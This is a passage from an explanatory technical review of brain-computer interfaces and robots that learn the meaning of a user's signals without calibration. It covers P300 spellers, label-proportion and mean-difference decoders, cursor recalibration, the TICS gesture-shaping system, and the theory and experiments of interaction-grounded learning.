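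Choosing a letter took two selections, one for a group of letters and one for a letter within it. Each person spelled three blocks of 15 letters with a decoder that started from scratch every time, and three with a decoder calibrated on 30 selections.

| | Calibrated decoder | Untrained decoder, live | Untrained decoder, after re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct selections | 92.1% | 67% | 80% |
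| Correct letters | 86% | 52% | 69% |

In the re-analysis, the computer decodes the whole block again with the final decoder. This corrects many early mistakes, so a person can keep writing while the first letters are still wrong. The re-analysis failed in three of the 30 blocks, the same three in which the person never gained control.

The calibration session produces no text, and in a block of the same length the untrained decoder recovered about ten of the 15 letters, so the calibrated decoder's advantage is smaller than it first appears. The researchers also joined each person's six blocks into one long simulated session without resets. The untrained decoder was then significantly worse only for the first 20 selections, and late in the session it was somewhat better than the calibrated one, which could not adapt. Because the simulation used recordings, it doesn't show whether people would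 have kept concentrating through a longer run of early mistakes.

### What a language model adds

The speller described so far treats every character as equally likely. A language model can replace these equal probabilities with ones that depend on the preceding text. In English, "u" is much more probable than "x" after a "q". Using the language model changes only the prior in Bayes' rule. In an untrained speller, the new prior makes the current letter easier to identify and also improves the labels on which the decoder trains next.

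Kindermans and colleagues write that language models shortened the warm-up period in their earlier offline tests. Starting from a decoder trained on other people shortened it more, and the decoder could then adapt to the new user without labels. The language model's prior depends on the person writing ordinary text in the expected language, so it would help less with a password or an unusual name. A strong prior could also turn correct letters into wrong ones, which would then become wrong labels.

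A language model can also speed up a speller without helping to calibrate it. *ChatBCI* (2024) describes a P300 speller that uses a large language model to suggest whole words. Its seven users still began with a calibration session in which the correct key lit up green.

### Recovering two averages from two mixtures

EM is not guaranteed to find a good decoder. In *Learning from label proportions in brain-computer interfaces*, Hübner, Verhoeven and colleagues (2017) use proportions more directly, with such a guarantee, and explain the method with a puzzle about weights. Together, 50 men and 40 women weigh 6,600 kilograms, while 40 men and 60 women weigh 7,100. Nobody has been weighed individually, but the two totals give two equations with two unknowns, and the only solution is an average of 80 kilograms for men and 65 for women.

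In a speller, the two unknowns are the average response to wanted flashes, $\mu_+$, and the average response to all others, $\mu_-$. An ordinary speller gives only one equation, because the proportion is always one in six. Hübner and colleagues therefore changed the flashing so that there were two kinds of sequence. In one, every letter flashes three times in eight. In the other, every letter flashes twice in 18. Whichever letter the person wants, the average responses to the two sequences are

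$$\mu_1 = \tfrac{3}{8}\mu_+ + \tfrac{5}{8}\mu_- \qquad\qquad \mu_2 = \tfrac{2}{18}\mu_+ + \tfrac{16}{18}\mu_-$$

Solving for the two unknowns gives

$$\mu_+ = 3.37\,\mu_1 - 2.37\,\mu_2 \qquad\qquad \mu_- = -0.42\,\mu_1 + 1.42\,\mu_2$$

Suppose that at one electrode, 150 milliseconds after a flash, the voltage averages −3 microvolts in the first sequence and −0.89 in the second. The formulas then give an average of about −8 microvolts for wanted flashes and about 0 for the others. The computer does this calculation for each of the 174 measurements per flash. It also estimates the covariance of the measurements from all the flashes together, which doesn't require labels. These averages and the covariance are enough to build a standard linear decoder, which scores each flash and chooses the letter with the highest total.

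The procedure cannot swap the labels here, because the first sequence would then contain five wanted flashes in eight, and the designers know it contains three. The procedure also learns the decoder without a list of letters, which it needs only to choose a letter afterwards.

The large coefficients amplify noise, because multiplying a noisy average by 3.37 also multiplies its noise by 3.37. With the 68 flashes used for each letter, estimating the average response to wanted flashes without labels takes about eight times as much data as estimating it equally precisely with labels. More extreme proportions would reduce the amount of data needed, but they would require flashing many more letters at once or adding more dummy symbols to the screen.

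The guarantee holds if a wanted flash evokes the same average response in both sequences. This could easily fail, since the brain also responds to brightness, and a sequence that lights up more symbols is brighter. The equations would then treat a difference in brightness as a difference in attention. To prevent this, Hübner and colleagues added ten dummy symbols so that every flash lit up 12 symbols. They also mixed the two sequences at random so that tiredness would affect both equally. One of their 26 tests for differences between the sequences was significant, in a person whose spelling still went well.

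Thirteen people each spelled a 63-character sentence three times, and the decoder started from scratch each time. On average, 84.5% of the characters were correct. Accuracy was lowest during the first seven characters, or about three minutes, and averaged 90.2% after that. The method worked poorly for one person with weak signals. After re-analysis with the final decoder, ten of the 13 people had at most one error.

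Hübner and colleagues also ran EM on the same recordings. After five characters, its decoders ranged from worse than chance to almost perfect, depending on the random start, while those based on proportions were all moderately good. By the end of the sentence, EM was usually better, so it makes sense to start with proportions and refine the result with EM. But the speller was slow, at no more than 2.4 characters a minute, partly because of the dummy symbols.

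### Recent spellers without calibration

The mean-difference method in *UMM* needs neither special sequences nor repeated EM updates. It picks the letter whose flashes produce an average brain response that differs most from the average response to the other flashes. It weights this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, so measurements that vary a lot anyway count for less. On recordings from 25 people, including the 13 in Hübner and colleagues' study, it got 3,651 of 3,654 letters right, and it usually worked from the first letter. On recordings from another 54 people, it got 99.47% of letters right.

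These were replays of good recordings from healthy people. For eight people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that causes paralysis, accuracy was 77.86%, compared with 97.5% for the calibrated decoder in the original study. The main problem was early mistakes. If the method picks a letter in the wrong row and the wrong column, all the flashes it treats as wanted are actually unwanted, and the difference between the averages is reversed. The method measures only the size of the difference, so it can't detect the reversal, and it carries the reversed averages over to the next letter. One version got every letter wrong for three of the eight patients.

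This is a label swap, caused by the computer learning from its own mistakes. Flashing random sets of letters makes it less likely, because a wrong letter then usually shares some flashes with the right one. The computer can also detect a swap by running a second copy of the method that ignores earlier letters. If using the earlier letters hardly increases the method's confidence, the stored averages are probably wrong.

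In *Exploring new territory*, Thielen, Sosulski and Tangermann (2024) extended the mean-difference idea to code-modulated spellers, in which each option flickers in its own rapid pattern. They compared it with the leading calibration-free method for these spellers and found that both worked but had different strengths.

Other recent work uses large pretrained networks. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Calibration-Free c-VEP BCIs* (2026) reports 71.8% accuracy from one second of EEG on code-modulated data, leaving out one participant. The study that collected the data used 672 seconds of calibration. On a second dataset, the network did worse than the original study, which reached 93.7% after 214 seconds of calibration. A small amount of calibration data improved the network's accuracy considerably. *SpellerSSL* (2025) pretrains a network on unlabelled EEG and reduces the calibration a P300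 speller needs by up to 60%. Pretraining therefore reliably shortens calibration, but the best accuracy still requires some.

Self-calibration has moved beyond spellers. *Self-Calibrating BCIs* (Grizou, de la Torre-Ortiz and Ruotsalo, 2025) describes a way to find a face that someone has in mind. A face-generating network represents each face as a point in a 512-dimensional space, so there is no finite list of targets. For any candidate face, the computer calculates its distance from each face shown on the screen and trains a model to predict those distances from the EEG. It then compares the model's error with that of a model trained on shuffled EEG. The best guess is the candidate whose model improves most on its shuffled counterpart.

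The comparison with shuffled data is necessary because a candidate far from every face on the screen is nearly the same distance from all of them, and nearly equal distances are easy to predict without any information from the brain. In place of a list of possible tasks, the method assumes that distances between faces in the network's space match the way the brain responds to them. If they didn't, no candidate would make the EEG predictable.

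Grizou and colleagues recorded 9,234 responses from 29 people. In a separate study with 53 people, the faces their method generated were indistinguishable from the targets. But the experiments used recorded responses instead of following one person's search as it happened. Because participants had different targets in mind, the researchers paired their responses with newly generated faces at the same distances from a common target. They also reduced the search space to ten dimensions.

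### Where the cursor was going

People with electrodes implanted in the brain can move a cursor by trying to move it with their hand. A decoder turns the activity of their nerve cells into a direction and speed. The recorded activity changes over days and weeks, so the decoder gets worse and the user has to stop and recalibrate.

The cursor's path can provide the missing labels. Suppose the user wants a button directly to the right, but the decoder has drifted and sends the cursor up and to the right. The user corrects the path and clicks the button. The computer can then infer that the user was aiming at the button all along, and relabel the first part of the recording as "right" instead of "up and right". Retraining on these labels corrects the drift while the user operates the device normally.

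*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* describes a system that infers the user's target with a hidden Markov model, which models something that changes step by step and can be observed only through noisy evidence. The system kept a decoder up to date for one person over a month of live use, and over two months in simulations. In both, it did better than methods that adjust new recordings until their overall statistics match the old ones. On recordings that span five years, the statistical methods appeared to build up errors, while inferring targets did not. The system also worked offline on recordings of someone using a home computer freely, which is harder than reaching for targets set by an experimenter.

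This method assumes that people mostly head for a target and keep the same one for a while. A user who is drawing, or who changes their mind halfway, would give the computer misleading labels. The method also needs a decoder that already works to some extent, so it can keep a decoder current but can't provide the first one. If the cursor moved at random, the computer couldn't infer from its path where the user wanted to go, and would have no basis for relabelling the recordings.

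Starting with no decoder requires a stronger assumption. Iturrate and colleagues cite work by Orsborn and colleagues, who began with an implanted decoder that behaved randomly and updated it during use, assuming that a target should be reached in a straight line. The computer can infer the intended direction from this assumption only if it has the target's location. An experimenter who sets the targets can provide that, but someone browsing the web at home can do so only through a calibration exercise.

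### Learning instructions from a reward

A robot can also work out what a person's signals mean if it has another way to find out whether it is doing well. Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) give a robot either a reward for completing the task or feedback it already understands, such as a nod for "correct" and a shake of the head for "wrong", in *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*. The teacher can also make gestures that tell the robot what to do next. The robot can recognise each gesture but doesn't know which action it stands for.

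Their system, TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping), has four parts:

- the **task model** learns which action is best in each state, from reward or feedback;
- the **contingency model** records which gesture the teacher made in each state, and keeps the most frequent one in case some were mistakes;
- the **instruction model** learns which action each gesture stands for;
- the **shaping component** decides whether to follow the task model or the instruction model.

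The instruction model learns by copying. Whenever the task model changes its preference $p(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$, the instruction model makes the same change for the gesture $i$ that belongs to that state:

$$\delta p(i,a) = \delta p(s,a)$$

For example, a teacher might raise an open hand at every junction in a maze where the robot should go north. At the first such junction, the robot tries east and the teacher shakes their head, so the robot lowers its preference for east, both at this junction and wherever it sees a raised hand. It then tries north and gets a nod. The robot has no experience of the next junction where the teacher raises a hand, but it already favours north there because of the gesture.

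For each model, the shaping component calculates the difference in probability between the two most probable actions, then follows the model with the larger difference. Early on, this is often the instruction model, because it combines experience from every state where the teacher makes the same gesture.

Instructions can greatly reduce how much the robot has to learn. Without them, it has to learn a preference for every action in every state, whereas with them it has to learn one gesture for each state and a preference for every action under each gesture. For 864 states, nine actions and nine gestures, this means learning 945 things instead of 7,776. The reduction disappears if the teacher uses almost as many different gestures as there are states.

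Najar and colleagues tested this with a simulated teacher on two tasks, sorting objects and navigating a maze. When the teacher made no mistakes, 99% of training sessions succeeded within the number of steps shown in the table.

| Task | Learns from | Without gestures | With gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting | feedback | 503 | 103 |
| Maze | feedback | 393 | 39 |
| Sorting | reward | 2,476* | 1,298 |
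| Maze | reward | about 25,000 | 3,011 |

*716 of the 1,000 sessions never settled on the shortest solution, and the figure leaves them out.

Gestures also reduced the teacher's work. Even in the worst session, sorting took 159 signals, counting both gestures and feedback, compared with 563 when the teacher gave only feedback. Part of this reduction depends on a screen that shows which gesture the robot has stored for the current state, so the teacher does not repeat it.

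In the simulations with feedback on every step, the gestures generally still helped when the robot received the wrong gesture 30% of the time. When half were wrong, learning the maze took 1,756 steps, more than four times as many as without gestures.

A less obvious problem was that the robot in the maze could misinterpret instructions when it learned only from reward and the teacher gave instructions in no more than half of the states. Many squares had two equally good moves. If the teacher's gesture meant "north" but the robot had found that east worked just as well, it learned that the gesture meant "east" and then made mistakes in other squares. The robot needed about 67,000 steps with instructions in half the states, but only 25,000 with no instructions. The problem disappeared when each square had only one best move, or when the teacher also gave feedback. So a reward is enough to interpret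 instructions only if it favours the same actions as the teacher.

Najar and colleagues then tried the sorting task on a real Baxter robot, with nods and head shakes as feedback and nine hand gestures as instructions. In the harder version, where the robot also had to consider each object's colour and size, it learned the task within 24 minutes with gestures but had not fully learned it after an hour without them. Gestures also reduced the number of signals the teacher gave per session from 466 to about 215.

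Each condition had only four sessions, and the teacher in all of them was Najar, who had helped design the system and gave feedback on every step. The results show that the method can work on a real robot, but not how well it would work with a teacher who forgets to nod or uses two gestures for the same action.

TICS doesn't need a list of possible tasks, but it needs reward or feedback that the robot can already interpret. Without either, the robot's preferences would never change and the gestures would never gain a meaning. If the robot mistook nods for head shakes, it would learn the wrong actions and associate the gestures with them. Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer's robot also relied on signals it already understood, using eight known symbols to learn eight others. The teacher's gestures are optional in TICS, because the robot could eventually learn the task without them.

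## Can a machine learn without a list of possible tasks?

*Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) describes learning without a list of tasks and without the reward or familiar feedback that TICS relies on. Its examples include a smart speaker that learns from its owner's own ways of showing pleasure or annoyance, and a robot that learns a user's personal hand gestures. A follow-up, *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback* (Xie, Saran and colleagues, 2022), cites Grizou and colleagues' 2014 work as an earlier study of the same problem. But interaction-grounded learning (IGL) builds on a different branch of machine learning, research on bandit problems.

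### From contextual bandits to hidden rewards

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among the same few actions without knowing how much reward each one gives. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In a contextual bandit, the learner first receives some information about the situation, called the context, then chooses one of $K$ actions and finds out the reward for that action only.

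For example, the context might be a picture of a handwritten digit, and the actions the ten possible guesses. The reward is 1 for a right guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the learner guesses 4 and gets a reward of 0, it can rule out 4 but isn't told the right answer, as it would be in ordinary supervised learning. The guess also doesn't affect which picture comes next, whereas moving a cursor determines where its next move starts.

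IGL hides the reward. Each action still produces a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, but this is now a latent reward, which the learner never observes. The learner receives only a signal $y$, called the feedback vector, such as a sound or an EEG recording. It has to choose two things together:

- a **policy** $\pi$, which gives the probability of each action in each context, from a policy class $\Pi$;
- a **decoder** $\psi$, which turns a signal into a number between 0 and 1 as an estimate of how likely the action was to have succeeded, from a decoder class $\Psi$.

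The value of a policy, $V(\pi)$, is its average latent reward, which here is the share of its actions that succeed. The learner tries to find the policy with the highest value but cannot measure any policy's value directly.

These classes can be very large. In the digit experiment described below, each class contains every linear classifier of a certain form, so the learner searches by gradually adjusting weights instead of testing hypotheses one by one.

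### Three assumptions

The learner cannot succeed without some assumptions about the signals. Xie and colleagues (2022) show this with a signal that merely repeats the context and the action. After guessing 4, the learner would get back the same picture and the number 4. Anyone who can read digits could work out the reward from this, but the learner already had both. If an algorithm succeeds in one environment of this kind, it must fail in another that produces the same observations but rewards different guesses.

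The 2021 paper makes three assumptions:

1. The signal carries information about the latent reward.
2. The signal depends on the context and the action only through the reward. In symbols, $y \perp (x, a) \mid r$, where $x$ is the context and $a$ the action.
3. Random actions usually fail.

For the smart speaker, the second assumption means that the owner reacts to a good answer the same way whether the question was about the weather or about music. Xie and colleagues find this reasonable for a speaker but not for raw EEG, in which successive signals are correlated. Later versions of IGL weaken this assumption.

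### Why the learner needs a bad policy

The learner can use a decoder $\psi$ to estimate how successful a policy $\pi$ is by calculating the decoded value $V(\pi,\psi)$, which is the decoder's average output when the learner follows that policy. Choosing the policy and decoder with the highest decoded value doesn't work, because a decoder that outputs 1 for every signal would always score highest. Another problem is that if a decoder reads every signal backwards, a policy's decoded value rises as its true value falls.

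To see how to repair this, let $\psi_1$ be the decoder's average output after a success and $\psi_0$ its average output after a failure. A policy succeeds in a share $V(\pi)$ of cases and fails in the rest, so

$$V(\pi,\psi) = V(\pi)\,\psi_1 + (1 - V(\pi))\,\psi_0 = \psi_0 + V(\pi)\,\Delta\psi, \qquad \Delta\psi = \psi_1 - \psi_0$$

The term $\psi_0$ is the part that an over-generous decoder can inflate. It is the same for every policy, so it disappears if the learner subtracts the decoded value of some other policy. Xie and colleagues subtract that of a policy known to do badly, $\pi_{\text{bad}}$, which is usually random choice:

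$$V(\pi,\psi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}},\psi) = \big(V(\pi) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi$$

The learner can estimate the left side from its signals, even though it cannot observe the true values on the right side. A decoder that always outputs 1 has a $\Delta\psi$ of zero, so it now scores zero with every policy.

Suppose a decoder outputs 0.8 on average after a success and 0.3 after a failure, so $\Delta\psi$ is 0.5. Random guessing among ten digits is right 10% of the time, so its decoded value is 0.35. A policy that is right 60% of the time has a decoded value of 0.6, and its score is the difference, 0.25. A policy that is right 90% of the time scores 0.4. The decoder is far from perfect, but it ranks the two policies correctly.

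The second assumption makes this possible. If the signal depends only on the reward, $\psi_1$ and $\psi_0$ are the same whichever policy the learner follows, so the decoder's mistakes affect all policies equally. A poor decoder brings the scores closer together, so the learner needs more data to tell them apart.

### The swapped solution

The score is a product, so it is also positive when both factors are negative. This happens when a policy does worse than random choice and the decoder labels successes as failures. The score therefore has two peaks, one with the best policy and the best decoder, and the other with the worst policy and a reversed decoder. The second peak is a label swap, where the learner avoids every success because it interprets the teacher's approval as disapproval.

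If one action is right in each context and the decoder can be perfect, the true solution scores $(1 - 1/K) \times 1$ and the swapped one scores $(0 - 1/K) \times (-1)$.

| Number of actions | Success rate of random choice | Score of the true solution | Score of the swapped solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The true solution is far ahead when there are ten actions, because a policy can beat random guessing by much more than it can fall below it. With two actions, a learner that explores randomly can't decide between the solutions.

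Xie and colleagues turn this into a formal condition, with asterisks for the best policy and the best decoder:

$$\big(V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\text{bad}})\big)\,\Delta\psi^* \;\ge\; V(\pi_{\text{bad}}) + \eta$$

The margin $\eta$ must be greater than zero. No swapped solution can score more than $V(\pi_{\text{bad}})$, since a policy cannot do worse than always failing and $\Delta\psi$ cannot go below −1. If the best policy is always right, the best decoder's $\Delta\psi$ must exceed 0.11 with ten actions and 0.5 with three. With two actions, it would have to exceed 1, which is impossible.

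The condition is stricter than necessary if the decoder class contains the reverse of each of its decoders, as it did in the experiments. Noisy signals then lower both peaks by the same factor, so with ten actions the true solution still scores nine times as high as the swapped one. But the absolute difference shrinks, so the learner needs more signals to detect it.

With two actions, a policy worse than random would also break the tie. If that policy were right 20% of the time, the true solution would score 0.8 and the swapped one 0.2. But the opposite action would then be right 80% of the time, so the designer would already have given the learner most of the task.

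*Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses a related condition that applies to each context separately. The success probabilities of the $K$ actions must add up to less than $K/2$, and at least one action must have a high enough probability. When there are two actions and exactly one is right, the probabilities add up to 1, which equals $K/2$, so this condition excludes that case too.

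### The E2G algorithm

Xie and colleagues call their algorithm Explore-Exploit Ground learning, or E2G. It alternates between random actions, which provide the data, and actions chosen by the best policy so far. In each round, the learner

1. takes one random action and stores the context, action and signal;
2. finds the policy and decoder with the highest score on all the stored data;
3. follows that policy for a number of steps, without storing the results.

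The second step has to estimate how policies would do from data that none of them collected. It does this by finding the policy and decoder that maximise the average of

$$K\,\pi(a \mid x)\,\psi(y) - \psi(y)$$

over the stored rounds. A random action matches the choice of a given policy about once in $K$ rounds, and multiplying by $K$ makes up for the rounds in which it doesn't. With 60,000 random guesses at digits, about 6,000 are guesses that any particular policy would have made. The signals from those rounds show how the policy would look to the decoder, while the signals from all 60,000 show how random guessing looks.

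With too little data, the swapped solution could look better than the correct one by chance. The learner therefore acts only at random for the first $2K^2/\eta^2$ rounds, times a factor that grows with the logarithm of the sizes of the two classes. Without that factor, ten actions with a margin of 0.8 require about 313 rounds, and a margin of 0.1 requires 20,000. The learner then follows its policy for longer and longer stretches between random actions.

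Xie and colleagues prove a limit on the learner's regret, which is the number of successes it misses, on average, compared with following the best policy from the start. Over $T$ steps, with high probability,

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{K^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}}{\Delta\psi^*} + \frac{2K^2}{\eta^2}\right)$$

The $\tilde{O}$ means the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, so it describes how regret grows but not its size. If the learner runs for 1,000 times as many steps, the first term grows only 100-fold, and the average loss per step falls to a tenth. Halving $\Delta\psi^*$ doubles this term. The second term is the regret from the warm-up, which the learner does once to find out which way round the meanings go.

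The proof assumes that the learner finds the highest-scoring pair in the second step. In practice, a computer usually improves the weights in small steps and can stop at the lower of the two peaks. Xie and colleagues found that this happened easily and added two remedies.

One is to restart training with new weights if the score stays too low, since with ten actions and enough data the swapped solution cannot score much above 0.1. The other is to check how the decoder classifies the signals that followed random actions. Most of those actions should have failed, so if the decoder classifies more than half of the signals as successes, the program replaces $\psi$ with $1 - \psi$. This check needs much less data than restarts alone. It could even resolve some two-action problems, if both actions fail most of the time.

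### The digit experiment

The researchers tested IGL on the digit-guessing task. The program showed the learner a picture of a handwritten digit, and the learner guessed the digit. The program then showed a picture of another handwritten digit, a 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong. The learner had no information about what the second picture meant.

The learner trained on 60,000 random guesses. For comparison, the researchers trained a contextual bandit, which received the reward itself, and a supervised classifier, which received the right answers. All three used linear models. The table gives the average and standard deviation over 16 trials.

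| Method | What it received after a guess | Digits named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | the right answer | 90.6% ± 1.0 |
| Contextual bandit | the reward | 85.6% ± 4.5 |
| IGL | a picture of a 0 or a 1 | 82.2% ± 4.3 |

Most of the gap with supervised learning arose because the feedback showed only whether a guess was right. Hiding the reward behind a picture widened the gap by another 3.4 percentage points, which is less than the variation between trials. E2G also learned the task when run step by step. It first made 4,000 random guesses, then followed each further random guess with two or three guesses from its current policy.

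This is good evidence that the objective works when its assumptions hold, but the experiment guaranteed that they would. A program simulated the feedback. It never misjudged a guess, and it picked each 0 or 1 at random, regardless of the picture or the guess. The two kinds of signal were also easy to tell apart.

The method may be fragile even when the assumptions hold. In *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning*, Hu, Farnia and Leung (2024) repeated the task with noisy feedback. In one version, a handwritten letter replaced 10% of the signals, "t" after a right guess and "f" after a wrong one. E2G's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 25.0%. With three other kinds of noise, which also depended on the picture, the guess or both, accuracy was between 15% and 22%.

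Hu and colleagues say that noise makes the signals after successes and failures harder to distinguish. This explanation fits the other three kinds of noise, which could produce a picture of a 1 after a wrong guess. It is less convincing for the letters, which still depend only on the reward. A decoder that read the digits correctly and gave every letter the same value would have a $\Delta\psi$ of 0.9, so the true solution would score 0.81, far above the swapped one. The researchers' own method reached 71.0% with the same letters, so the signals still contained enough information. It is more likely that training E2G failed to find the best pair. The noise-free accuracy and its spread match the 2021 figures to the decimal, so Hu and colleagues may have reused them. If so, part of the drop could come from differences between the two implementations.

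### Why not sort the signals first?

A simpler method would also have worked in the digit experiment. A clustering program could sort the feedback pictures into 0s and 1s without any labels. Random guesses usually fail, so the larger group must be the failures. The learner could then treat the problem as an ordinary contextual bandit.

Xie and colleagues prove that this can fail badly in other cases. They construct ten environments, numbered 0 to 9, in which the learner again guesses digits. In environment 3, a right guess produces a picture of a 3, and a wrong guess produces a picture of any of the other nine digits with equal probability. The other environments follow the same pattern with their own numbers, so in environment 7, a 7 means "right" and any other digit means "wrong".

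If the learner guesses at random in environment 3, it is right 10% of the time, so 10% of the feedback pictures are 3s. The remaining 90% are divided equally among the other nine digits, 10% each. The mixture of pictures is the same in all ten environments, so a program that looks only at the feedback has to interpret it the same way in each one, even with unlimited data.

The learner fails in at least one environment, whichever interpretation it chooses. Suppose its interpretation gives pictures of a 3 the lowest average reward. In environment 3, the learner would then try to avoid 3s and guess wrong every time.

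IGL can solve all ten because it considers the signals together with the contexts and actions. In environment 3, a policy that always names the digit correctly gets a 3 every time, while random guessing gets one 10% of the time. With a decoder that treats 3 as success, the correct policy scores 0.9. If the decoder treats 7 as success instead, no policy scores above about 0.01, because even one that is always wrong gets a 7 only one time in nine, barely more often than random guessing. The swapped solution, in which everything except a 3 counts as success, scores 0.1.

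The proof applies to methods that interpret the signals without using what the learner saw and did. It doesn't rule out clustering when the signals form two obvious groups, or methods that sort signals and actions together. The task-list methods avoid the problem much as IGL does, by labeling each signal according to the move before it.

### What each approach requires

The table compares IGL in its 2021 form with the 2014 method of Grizou and colleagues.

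| | Task-list method | IGL |
|---|---|---|
| Possible tasks | a finite list that includes the true task | a policy class that includes a good policy |
| What the teacher comments on | a protocol that gives the label of every move under every task | whether the action succeeded |
| Possible meanings | a finite set, such as "correct" and "incorrect" | success and failure |
| How signals relate to meanings | fixed and learnable | fixed and learnable |
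| What rules out a label swap | moves that have the same label under both tasks | random actions that usually fail |
| Effects of actions | a model of where each action leads | not needed, since actions do not affect later contexts |

Both approaches make the independence assumption, which is that the signal depends on the move only through its label. Grizou and colleagues' method makes it because their decoder uses the same two distributions of signals, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect", for every cursor position and move.

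The policy class partly replaces the list of tasks, because it limits which policies the learner considers. On the five-by-five grid, each of the 25 targets corresponds to one policy for moving the cursor. If the learner could instead choose any of the five actions in each square independently, there would be $5^{25}$ policies, or about $3 \times 10^{17}$. No computer could test them one by one, as the task-list method does, but the amount of data required by the theory depends only on the logarithm of the number of policies. That logarithm is 12.5 times as large for $5^{25}$ policies as for 25, so allowing all of them would make learning slower but not hopeless.

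Once a task-list method has identified the target, it can work out the best move in squares that the cursor has never visited. A learner without a list can't generalise in this way if it treats every square separately, because it has to try actions in each one. To generalise, it needs a policy class in which experience in one context affects choices in others, such as the linear classifiers used for pictures of digits. Choosing such a class takes some knowledge of the task, though less than listing every possible goal.

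The experiments also used very different amounts of data. In live tests, the cursor's first target took an average of 85 moves in one study and 165 in another. E2G's warm-up alone took 4,000 random guesses, which would take a teacher three hours and 20 minutes at one signal every three seconds. The full set of 60,000 would take 50 hours. The comparison is indirect because the digit learner also had to learn to read handwriting, while the cursor's software started with a map of the grid. Still, it suggests that a short list is worth using when a designer can write one.

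Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) write in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* that all the earlier IGL work they knew of was limited to single steps. Their algorithm handles sequences of actions in which the teacher reacts once, at the end, as a user might judge a chatbot's final answer after several exchanges. The learner must first find out how to reach the possible end states often enough to collect feedback there. The proven limit on its regret grows as $T^{3/4}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$, so the guarantee improves more slowly with experience.

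The longer sequences also add an ambiguity, because in some end states every action may be equally good or bad, for instance when a chatbot gives the same poor answer whatever it does. The feedback there cannot show how good the state is, so the designer has to supply its value. In the other end states, the learner still relies on the assumption that most actions fail.

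## What if the signal also depends on the action, the situation or the person?

Interaction-grounded learning, as Xie and colleagues proposed it in 2021, assumes that a signal depends only on whether the action succeeded. People's reactions often contain more information. Someone who asks a smart speaker for piano music and gets jazz might say "not jazz", which both rejects the action and names it. Brain signals can also depend on both the action and its success. If a computer guesses which number a person is thinking of and shows its guess on a screen, a recording of the person's brain activity contains a response to seeing that number and a response to whether it was right.

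The same signal can also mean different things from different people. *Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from recommender systems, which choose what to show people online. In one study it cites, older users clicked on recommendations more than three times as often as younger ones. In another, readers clicked 15% of the time on news articles they strongly disliked. A system that counts every click as approval would be wrong about what some of these people like.

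Later versions of IGL weaken the assumption in two ways. In the table, $x$ is the context, $a$ the action, $r$ the latent reward and $y$ the signal.

| Version | What may affect the signal besides the reward | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Original | nothing | $y \perp (x, a) \mid r$ |
| Action-inclusive | the action | $y \perp x \mid a, r$ |
| Personalised | the context, including who the person is | $y \perp a \mid x, r$ |

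None of these versions lets the signal depend freely on both the action and the context, because the signal could then just repeat them. Maghakian and colleagues call the unrestricted case intractable, but they think a limited form of joint dependence might be manageable.

### When the signal includes the action

The 2022 paper by Xie and colleagues has a small example of how the original method fails. There are ten equally common contexts, numbered 1 to 10, and the learner has to guess the number. The signal is the guess itself if the guess is wrong, and the last digit of the next number up if it is right. A signal of 5 therefore means "right" after a guess of 4 and "wrong" after a guess of 5.

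The original objective compares the signals a policy receives with those from random guessing. Here a perfect policy and random guessing both produce each digit 10% of the time, so the perfect policy scores zero with any decoder. A policy that always guesses 1 gets a 1 back 90% of the time, so it scores 0.8 with a decoder that treats 1 as success. The learner would choose this useless policy over the perfect one. (The paper pairs the policy with a decoder that looks for a 2 and gives a score of 0.9. This appears to be a slip, but the conclusion holds.)

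The solution is to train a separate decoder for each action. In the rounds where the learner guessed 4, every signal is a 4 or a 5, and the difference cannot come from the guess, which was always the same. The learner trains two models on these rounds. The predictor $f_a(x)$ estimates from the context whether the guess will succeed, and the decoder $\psi_a(y)$ estimates from the signal whether it did.

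Neither model has access to the reward, so the learner trains them to agree with each other. Two models that always output 0 would agree perfectly, so it also trains them to disagree on shuffled pairs, which combine the context of one round with the signal of another. The loss is the squared difference on real pairs minus the squared difference on shuffled ones, which simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_a = -2\,\text{Cov}\big(f_a(x),\, \psi_a(y)\big)$$

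Minimising this loss finds the two models whose outputs rise and fall together most strongly. For the guess of 4, the best predictor outputs 1 when the context is 4, and the best decoder outputs 1 when the signal is 5. Their covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

If both models reverse their outputs, the covariance is still 0.09. This label swap can happen separately for each action, so ten actions allow 1,024 combinations of correct and reversed decoders. To choose between them, the learner needs a baseline policy that is known to do badly, or known to do well, when it takes the action in question. Random guessing often works, since a guess of 4 is right in only one context in ten. If the decoder for 4 classifies more than half of its signals as successes, the learner reverses it. This works when every action fails in more than half of the contexts, so it cannot help with two actions that are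 each right half of the time.

Letting the signal depend on the action requires more data, because the learner has to find out what "no" means separately for each action. The theoretical requirement grows with the cube of the number of actions, so doubling the number of actions can require eight times as much data.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on 271 public classification datasets with at least three classes. The learner guessed the class of each example and then received two numbers, its own guess and either a 1 if the guess was right or a 0 if it was wrong, without being told what they meant. The table gives the average percentage of correct guesses.

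| Method | All 271 datasets | 83 datasets with at least 70,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | 25.3 | 22.6 |
| Original IGL | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| Action-inclusive IGL | 35.7 | 50.1 |
| Contextual bandit that receives the reward | 58.0 | 58.4 |

The original method did worse than giving the same answer every time. The new method came much closer to the bandit on the large datasets, which is expected because it divides its data between actions.

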